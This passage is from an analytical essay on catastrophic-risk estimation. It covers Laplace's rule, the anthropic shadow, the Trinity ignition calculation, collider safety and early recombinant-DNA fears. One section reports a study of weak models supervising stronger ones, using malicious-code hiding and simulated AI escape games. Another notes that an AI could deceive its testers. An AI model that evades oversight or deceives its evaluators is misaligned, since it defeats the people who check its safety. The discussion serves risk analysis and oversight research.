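Suppose that a fair list contained fifty feared technologies and that none of them had led to ruin. (Ruin would have left nobody to write the list, which is a separate reason for caution.) The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the next case will be the first bad one. It assumes that every case has the same unknown probability of ruin, and that before seeing any cases we regard all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases without ruin, the estimate for the next is

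1 / (*n* + 2)

For fifty cases this is 1/52, or about 1.9%.

An upper bound instead shows how large the risk could be without making the record surprising. If each technology had a 5.8% chance of causing ruin, a run of fifty without ruin would happen only one time in twenty. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 6%, three times the 2% that Aaronson would accept. Lowering the bound to 2% would take about 150 comparable cases without ruin, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

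Even fifty is too high a count of comparable cases, because hardly anyone thought that trains or radio would end civilization. The table gives the results for smaller counts. The last column is the chance of seeing no ruin if every technology had carried a 10% risk, roughly the figure Christiano gives for AI.

| Comparable cases without ruin | Laplace's estimate for the next | 95% upper bound | Chance of no ruin if the risk were 10% each |
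|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/52 (1.9%) | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 26% | 35% |
| 3 | 1/5 (20%) | 63% | 73% |

Fifty comparable cases would be strong evidence against a 10% risk, while three would be almost none.

The 1/5 in the bottom row is not evidence that AI is dangerous. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule puts the chance that a new invention will end civilization at one half, which is absurd, and three cases do little to correct it. Someone might instead start at 1 in 100 and hold that estimate as firmly as if it came from a hundred earlier cases. Three cases without ruin would lower it only to 1 in 103, and fifty would lower it to 1 in 150. There are so few comparable cases that people end up roughly where they began.

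The result depends mainly on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds in a new one. Critics of the fear can enlarge it by adding bicycles and jazz, and people who fear AI can shrink it until only AI is left. It would be fairer to choose cases by how they could have done harm and what would have stopped the harm from spreading, without looking at how they turned out. By that standard, writing and trains count for almost nothing, since neither could plausibly have killed everybody. Engineered organisms and nuclear weapons are much closer comparisons, and there are few others.

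LeCun and Andreessen are right that public alarm is weak evidence of danger, and anyone who puts the risk from AI at 10% needs better grounds than the number of worried people. But the record of failed scares can't show that the risk is below 1% or 2%, and people such as Aaronson and Häggström disagree about whether a risk of that size is tolerable.

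## Does human survival show that past risks were small?

Even a fairly compiled list of feared technologies that never led to ruin has a further limitation, because nobody would be left to compile it if a technology had wiped out humanity. Anyone who looks back will see an unbroken record of human survival, whether the past was safe or very dangerous. This is an observation selection effect, a limit on evidence that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them.

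Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* explains the general idea with a fishing net. If small fish slip through the net, a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. The survivorship bias in lists of foolish scares is easier to correct, because anyone can read about asbestos, whereas nobody would be left to read about human extinction.

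### Ten gambles

Suppose humanity took ten gambles and survived them all. Suppose also that either all ten were perfectly safe or each carried a 50% chance of extinction, and that these two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand. Survival was certain if the gambles were safe, but had a probability of only (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, if they were dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities. The odds that the gambles were safe therefore rise from even to 1,024 to 1.

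A skeptic may object that the survivors could not have observed anything except survival. On this view, they should compare only worlds in which somebody is alive after the tenth gamble. Humanity has survived in every such world, so survival has a probability of 1 under both explanations. Survival therefore favors neither explanation, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

The two answers differ only in whether the existence of people after the tenth gamble counts as evidence or is assumed from the start. Ordinary updating uses the probability of survival given that the gambles were dangerous, which is 1/1,024. The skeptic uses the probability of survival given both that the gambles were dangerous and that people exist after the tenth, which is 1. The skeptic can't justify this assumption just by saying that a world must contain observers at some time, because a world that ended at the third gamble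 contained people until then.

People who know that they survived the ten gambles can still ask how likely they were to do so. The difficulty is that they knew they were alive long before they thought about the odds, so taking survival for granted has some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* describes the same difficulty in the debate about why the laws of physics permit life. We have always known that life exists, so in one sense its probability is trivially 1. The philosopher Bradley Monton answers that anyone asking how probable life was must set that knowledge aside, and the same answer seems right for the ten gambles.

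### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this selection effect makes scientists underestimate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. The shadow is the set of disasters that we could not find in our own past because they would have prevented our existence. Ćirković had already pointed out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) that we cannot expect to find traces of a huge catastrophe in our recent past, even if one could happen tomorrow.

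Their model uses two numbers. *P* is the chance that a disaster happens in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. The chance that survivors will find a disaster in their past is then

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

In their example, an enormous eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and people survive the eruption in 50 of the other 500. So 550 worlds still have people, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, had an eruption. The true chance, one half, is 5.5 times as high.

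Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people who rely on the historical record would underestimate the danger by that factor, which grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they wrote, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". The skeptic's answer to the ten gambles is an example of this case.

### The case against the shadow

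The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it doesn't address the problem geologists face. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will find given a known true rate of eruptions, while a geologist has to infer that rate from what survivors have found.

Suppose that the chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11, that both seem equally likely at first, and that geologists find one eruption in eleven periods. Humanity's chance of surviving an eruption is again 10%. If the true chance is 1/2, survivors should expect to find one eruption in eleven periods, so among worlds with survivors, this record favors the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But humanity is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods at the lower rate as at the higher one. Together, the record and humanity's survival favor the lower rate by 72 to 1.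 One head in eleven coin tosses would favor a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same ratio. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues consider what survivors would find but neglect how unlikely survival would have been.

This assumes that survival counts as evidence, which the skeptic denies. Thomas defends the assumption by imagining Jill, who studies the Earth's history from the safety of Mars. She could have discovered that an eruption had killed everybody on Earth. If she finds that life has lasted a very long time with few eruptions, she should conclude that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological evidence. He also knows that he is Jack, but that has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

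In the online discussion of Thomas's paper under Rose's post of the same title (2024), Will Howard proposed a game in which a player survives many draws from a jar where a red ball means extinction. The player must then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk. Howard first thought that ordinary updating would mislead players, because only those who have never drawn a red ball get to choose. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game.

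Suppose the ten gambles are taken in 2,048 worlds, half of them safe and half with a 50% chance of destruction each time. On average, all 1,024 safe worlds and one dangerous world survive. If people in these 1,025 worlds trust their record and gamble again, half a world is lost on average. If they distrust it and choose the fixed 10% risk instead, about 102 are lost.

### Many planets

The idea of a shadow is easier to defend if there are many inhabited planets. Suppose a million planets each took the ten gambles, which were either safe on every planet or dangerous on every planet. Even in the dangerous case, about 977 planets would survive, so there would be observers either way. Similarly, people don't conclude from the Earth's mild climate that most planets are mild, because we could only have found ourselves on a mild one. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Scott Alexander asked why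 selection should affect our estimates of good conditions but not of bad ones. Trammell replied that the Earth's long history is poor evidence about other planets but good evidence that the Earth itself is hospitable and has not simply been lucky.

That reply works less well if all the planets share the same unknown level of danger. The answer then depends on which group of observers people should treat themselves as a random sample from. If the group includes only those who live after the tenth gamble, the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the shadow is real. If it includes everyone who ever lives on these planets, survival favors safety by 186 to 1, because hardly anybody lives that late in the dangerous case. This figure assumes generations of equal size, one before the first gamble and one after each. Some philosophers also give extra weight to possibilities that contain more observers, which brings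 the ratio back to 1,024 to 1.

Trammell and Lukas Finnveden agreed that the narrow group would probably produce a shadow, but neither could find anyone who had argued for using it. Bostrom's own standard also counts against it, since *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, a chapter of his book on the subject, treats an argument of this type as more rigorous the less it depends on how one defines the group. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, found that such effects depend heavily on the assumptions in a related puzzle, about whether people should infer from when they were born that humanity will end soon. Unless somebody gives a good reason for counting only late survivors, Thomas has the better argument, and survival is evidence of safety.

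### What the Earth's age can show

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, worked on a way to estimate natural risks without relying on human survival. They considered events that would destroy or sterilize a whole planet. Other planets provide evidence about many of these events. For example, none of the sun's other planets has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and we would probably have survived to notice if one had.

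The hardest case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore judged its likelihood from when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

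To put a number on this, they took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* and multiplied it by the chance that a region of space would last until then:

e^(−*t*/τ)

Here τ is the average time between catastrophes. The shorter it is, the more surprising it would be for observers to find themselves on a planet as young as ours. The chance that their planet would have formed as late as the Earth did is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion years. They concluded that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. Their method avoids the selection effect because it assumes that observers exist and uses only the formation dates of their planets.

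The physicist Adrian Kent soon pointed out, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), that the method works only for catastrophes that can also strike before a planet forms. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. If asteroids sterilize planets at a constant rate, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of lasting the few billion years that intelligent life needs, so the formation date is no evidence about the rate. The objection is sound for asteroids, but the bound can still apply to vacuum decay, which would destroy the region where a planet was going to form.

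Thomas reworked the calculation by counting the universe's 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, which raises the 95% limit for τ from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. In this case, the disagreement about selection effects changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

### Old dangers and new inventions

Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their bound does not generally cover disasters that people cause, such as nuclear war or the release of an engineered microbe. The calculation assumes a roughly constant danger that has been present for billions of years, and a new invention has no such history. They made an exception for particle accelerators, because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. Their list of dangers that do not depend on human activity includes a hostile race of space-colonizing robots, so the bound might apply to machines built by others, but it does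 not apply to machines that humans build.

Ordinary updating has the same limitation. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that relies on our species having lasted about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is one in 100 million per year than if it is one in 14,000. But humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving fifty years of a technology with a 1% annual risk of ruin, so fifty safe years favor "no risk" over "1% a year" by less than 2 to 1. Even if we accept Thomas's whole argument, we can learn very little about the risk of a new technology from our survival.

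In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) uses the anthropic shadow to argue that if we have survived by luck, some natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human action might set it off. The main example is runaway global warming. But this argument depends on the shadow being real. If long survival is evidence of safety, it is also evidence that no such catastrophe could be set off so easily.

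### Near misses and smaller disasters

Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it hides only disasters that would have left nobody to find them. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, a disaster that has a 50% chance of happening, and that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, looks only about 0.5% rarer than it is. They cite the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000, and the asteroid that struck Mexico about 65 million years ago. Both left plenty of evidence. The selection effect therefore gives no reason to distrust the record of the Cutter vaccine, asbestos or the false alarms that could have started a nuclear war.

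Near misses can also provide evidence about the disasters that nobody could have recorded. Suppose a dangerous gamble that did not kill everyone had a 50% chance of producing a visible near miss, while a safe gamble never produced one. Survivors of ten dangerous gambles would then have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding no near misses. If they find none, the odds in favor of safety are again 1,024 to 1, and this time the skeptic has to accept them because the calculation already accounts for survival.

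Near misses help us estimate a risk only where failures come in different sizes. Vacuum decay would give no near misses, because it either happens or doesn't, whereas reactors and vaccines have many small failures for every large one. LeCun and Tegmark's disagreement in Toronto was partly about whether AI is more like vacuum decay or more like reactors and vaccines.

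## What did the Trinity calculation settle, and could AI be bounded the same way?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it could, the first test would have killed everyone. As with vacuum decay, no smaller accident would have warned them, so they had to settle the matter by calculation. Their fear is one of the closest precedents for the fear of AI, because it came from experts inside the project and concerned the end of all life on Earth.

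### How the fear arose

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Such a bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Edward Teller hoped to use its heat to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. He then asked whether the same heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled the episode in an interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become the laboratory's director, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two talked it over at Compton's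 vacation home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure.

Bethe meanwhile worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other, found a runaway reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem more thoroughly. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. By then the fear had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi was offering bets on whether the air would catch fire. But when the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the senior officials watching, briefly thought the air had caught fire.

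### The calculation, step by step

The fullest early account of the reasoning is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 14, 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody could have relied on it when deciding to go ahead. It probably uses much the same arguments as the wartime calculations.

A nuclear fire can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared gains with losses at each temperature. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. The reaction they feared most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a fast-moving helium nucleus, called an alpha particle. It releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), about four million times as much energy as burning one atom of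 carbon.

In 1946 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overstated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV, and that all this energy would stay in the air nearby. They also did a slightly less pessimistic calculation, which allowed for nuclei repelling each other electrically and seldom touching when they move slowly. They found that explosions over the sea, which might add hydrogen to the air as steam, would make little difference.

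The main loss is radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

The reaction dies out if the factor is above 1. The factor is in the thousands at fairly low temperatures, but it falls as the air gets hotter and is only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

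That margin remained after all the exaggeration of the danger, though it sounds uncomfortably close to 1. The gains are proportional to the fusion rate, so if nitrogen fuses half as readily as assumed, the factor doubles to 3.2.

There was also a second, much larger margin, because no bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 meters through air, so many would escape a smaller fireball before they could heat it. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tons of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The report put the usable share at 1% at most. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million. In a still larger fireball, escaping radiation would carry off extra energy from the hot electrons through a process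 related to Compton scattering.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

### Later checks

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurements. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The question mattered more by then because hydrogen bombs could release up to a thousand times as much energy as the Trinity bomb.

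The fear returned in 1975, when the radiation physicist Horace Dudley wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The government asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, for an opinion. Its director replied with *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), which described new computer calculations with even more extreme assumptions. One simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times as powerful as any bomb ever tested, and assumed that nitrogen nuclei at high energies fuse five times as fast as they would if every collision caused fusion. The reactions soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. Another modeled the sea with over 100 times its real concentration of heavy hydrogen, and the burning died out there too. Batzel also cited evidence from stars, which contain nitrogen at high temperatures that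 astronomers have never seen burn abnormally fast.

In a more general analysis, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation "under any circumstances". They calculated that igniting an ocean would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as ours contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever tested.

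Bethe always maintained that the physicists had settled before Trinity whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke think the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible, because they had no measurements. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, since in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Both views seem right. The atmosphere could never have caught fire, but in 1945 the evidence for this was strong but incomplete.

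### Three in a million

Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved to be more than about three in a million. Buck reported this in a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Buck wrote that the calculated chance was "slightly less" and that the work continued, but she gave no separate figure for the risk. Many accounts say that Compton calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, but that figure was the most he would accept.

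Dudley quoted the number in 1975 as the probability of disaster. Later writers have changed it in both directions. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. A 2025 paper on AI, discussed below, gives it as three in 100,000, which is ten times larger.

There may never have been a calculation of the probability of ignition. LA-602 contains a ratio of energies but no probability, and Bethe insisted that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, because many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

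Still, the attitude that Buck's article attributes to Compton is a clear example of ruin reasoning. He supposedly said it would be better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". His limit was more than 6,000 times stricter than the 2% that Aaronson would accept for AI. Yet it did not stop the bomb, because the physicists could explain what would keep a nuclear fire from spreading. If the story is even roughly true, it counts against the claim that ruin reasoning would have blocked every important technology.

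### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Bethe's certainty depended on the calculation being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a very small risk, they give the chance of disaster only on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

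P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case in which the experts are right, and the second the case in which they have made a mistake. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed and, if so, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

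or just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

An assumed error rate of one in 1,000 is generous to experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would have to be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

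Their most telling example comes from the designers of nuclear weapons. On March 1, 1954, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics well enough, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a fuel ingredient that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

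An error of that size would have mattered for one of the two margins in LA-602 but hardly at all for the other. If the three physicists had underestimated the gains from fusion by a factor of two, the safety factor of 1.6 would have dropped below 1. But doubling the power of the bomb would have barely narrowed a gap of 100 million. A calculation with a huge margin can be wrong in many ways and still reach the right conclusion, but it can fail if some basic fact is unknown. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. It is more than 100 times older than that, and he was wrong partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

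### Colliders

Physicists have also calculated whether particle colliders put the whole planet at risk. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York, would create "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that theory made this very unlikely, and that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used the same argument for the Large Hadron Collider, a bigger machine near Geneva, and judged that any tiny black holes made there would pose "no conceivable danger".

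Another analysis put the risk from strangelets at less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. Ord and colleagues counted about thirty steps in its argument. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. The argument was in fact flawed because it ignored a selection effect, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but the experts had still missed a gap in an argument about the survival of the Earth.

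Ord and colleagues were more impressed by a 2008 study of black holes, because it gave three arguments for safety, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. According to several theories, any tiny black hole should evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, a black hole that didn't evaporate should also keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have produced such black holes, which would have become trapped inside the Earth, apparently without harm. If that is wrong too, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

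*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) is gloomier. It suggests that the collider's safety assessment may have something like a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of being flawed, and that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk. The one-in-10 figure comes from a survey of statistical results in two leading journals, where most of the mistakes were in rounding or copying, and a rounding error in a safety report doesn't make a collider dangerous. The important number is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is.

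An old objection to reasoning from this uncertainty is that it proves too much, because any argument could be wrong, including an argument that it is safe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can describe how a falling pencil would destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out. That reply works for pencils, but less well once somebody has described a plausible way for an action to cause ruin, as Teller did in 1942 and as many researchers have done for AI.

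### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) proposed doing for AI what Compton supposedly did for the bomb. It defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, has publicly put that probability at about 90%.

The research behind the proposal measured how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. The games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them, a debate in front of a judge, a contest to hide and detect malicious code, and a simulated escape from a fictional AI company. They gave each model a chess-style rating and fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game.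 They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised system were rated 400 points above its supervisor, a gap at which the better chess player is expected to win about ten games in eleven. The estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger one.

| Game | Estimated success of supervision |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
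| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate looks more successful than it is because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other games, supervision fails 86% to 91% of the time, which is close to Tegmark's figure. But the figure comes from a model fitted to games, and no known law supports that model. In the escape game, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and more capable models were no better at escaping than weaker ones. Most of the malicious code would have been obvious to a human programmer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that playing an escape game is very different from actually escaping, and present their work as a small first step.

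The formula of Ord and colleagues also applies to very high estimates, where doubt about the argument lowers the probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the games are a good guide to reality, and that the risk is 90% if they are and 2% if they are not. The total risk is then about 11%. If the chance that the games are a good guide is only 1%, the total risk is about 3%. Tegmark's calculation should therefore change people's estimates only to the extent that they trust the games, and so far there is little reason to trust them much.

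LA-602 had a firmer basis because most of the quantities it needed were known, including the electric charge of a nitrogen nucleus, the energy that fusion would release, and the rate at which hot electrons radiate. The rate of fusion was unknown, but LA-602 used a pessimistic guess based on the size of the nucleus, and the answer was still reassuring. Nobody can do this for AI at present, because the equivalent pessimistic guess is that a superhuman system defeats every attempt to control it, which already assumes that control fails.

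### Are there conservation laws for AI?

A better calculation for AI would need a firm limit that holds however clever the system is. Physics supplies a few. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which limits how much a computer can do with a given power supply. But this limit is far too high to be reassuring. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human intelligence at that power, and a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's chips may be far less efficient than brains, but that is a limit of current engineering, which engineers are trying to improve. The highest intelligence that physics allows may be far above the dangerous level, whereas the highest temperature that a bomb could produce was far below the dangerous one for nitrogen.

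The theory of computation sets limits too. Some problems have no general solution, and others would take longer than the age of the universe to solve exactly. But the same limits apply to people, and an AI system would not need perfect solutions to outperform a person.

The speed of physical action looks more promising as a limit. Thinking faster does not make concrete set or crops grow any sooner, and some experiments take months however well planned. An AI system that needed new factories would have to wait for them, and people might notice and intervene in the meantime. But a missile can cross an ocean in half an hour and a new virus can spread around the world in weeks, so a system that gained access to existing weapons or laboratories might not need to wait long. Delay also protects people only if they use the time well, whereas a fireball loses heat whether or not anyone acts.

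Nature offers no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument either, since no planet that we know of has ever built a superhuman AI.

Without such limits, estimates of the risk from AI have to come from judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that this is normal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100, and neither group had many launches to judge from. For AI that could threaten the species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

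It would be very hard to show that AI meets that standard. Suppose the chance of ruin would be 1% if a safety argument were wrong. To keep the total risk below one in 10 million, the argument could have at most a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, and few arguments are that reliable. Several separate arguments could together meet the standard, as with the black holes. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million, and the risk of ruin would be one in 100 million. But if there were a one in 1,000 chance that a shared weakness made all three wrong, the risk would rise to about one in 100,000, a hundred times what Price would allow. A shared weakness is easy to imagine for AI, because a system that could deceive the people testing it might undermine all three arguments at once.

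## What became of the fears of self-replicating organisms and nanomachines?

A nuclear fire in the air would have spread only if each burning region had heated the next one enough to ignite it. Living things spread far more easily, because each copy can make further copies at ordinary temperatures. In the 1970s biologists feared they might create a dangerous germ by accident. In the 1980s the engineer K. Eric Drexler pointed out that machines might one day spread by copying themselves too.

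Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the best-known example from Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that builds things atom by atom. It has about a billion atoms and puts a million in place every second, so it needs 1,000 seconds to build a copy of itself, about as long as a fast bacterium. If only the first machine did any building, there would be 36 copies after ten hours. But the copies build too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After *t* seconds, *N*₀ machines have become

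*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/1000)

Ten hours is 36 doublings, which turns one machine into more than 68 billion. In less than a day they would weigh a ton.

Because replicators multiply by doubling, a small release can quickly become a large one. A factory that spills a thousandth as much acid does roughly a thousandth of the damage, but a laboratory that releases a thousandth as many replicators delays the damage by only ten doublings, or less than three hours at Drexler's rate. Late detection is dangerous for the same reason, since replicators that have consumed a thousandth of their food supply are ten doublings from consuming all of it. Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for this kind of systemic, spreading harm.

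### What stops real replicators

If the machines replicated at Drexler's rate, they would outweigh the Earth within two days. The fastest bacteria replicate nearly as quickly, doubling every 15 to 20 minutes, but bacteria have existed for billions of years without outweighing the Earth.

Self-replicating organisms stop spreading mainly because they run out of food. A bacterium can digest only certain things, and only at a suitable temperature and acidity. A shortage of one nutrient is enough to limit its growth, as a lack of iron limits plankton in parts of the open ocean. The computer scientist Nick Szabo points out in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each one depends on the other organisms around it. The simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly, and Szabo suspects that replicators generally can't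 both grow fast and live anywhere. Growth also takes energy and gives off heat. Competitors take the same food, while viruses, microscopic predators and immune systems destroy many copies. Machines would face some of these limits too, and Freitas and Merkle add that the machines would wear out or suffer damage.

Such limits explain why no replicator has consumed the planet, but they can take effect too late to prevent a disaster. Smallpox spread for thousands of years. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen European rabbits. They had left most of their predators and diseases behind, and within a century there were hundreds of millions of them. The danger from any new replicator therefore depends partly on which of the usual limits it escapes.

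### Recombinant DNA

The biologists' fear began with SV40, a monkey virus that had contaminated the polio vaccine. Around 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was splicing DNA from SV40, which can cause tumors in animals. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried what would happen if the spliced DNA got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put it there, but he held off on further research with the spliced DNA because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who tended to think of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

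Other researchers soon put new genes into *E. coli*, and in July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories feared that the new genes would spread among people, animals, plants and other bacteria "with unpredictable effects". They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science. They wanted it to last only until scientists understood the hazards better or knew how to stop the spread. Many scientists protested, but all of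 them observed the pause, which was the first of its kind.

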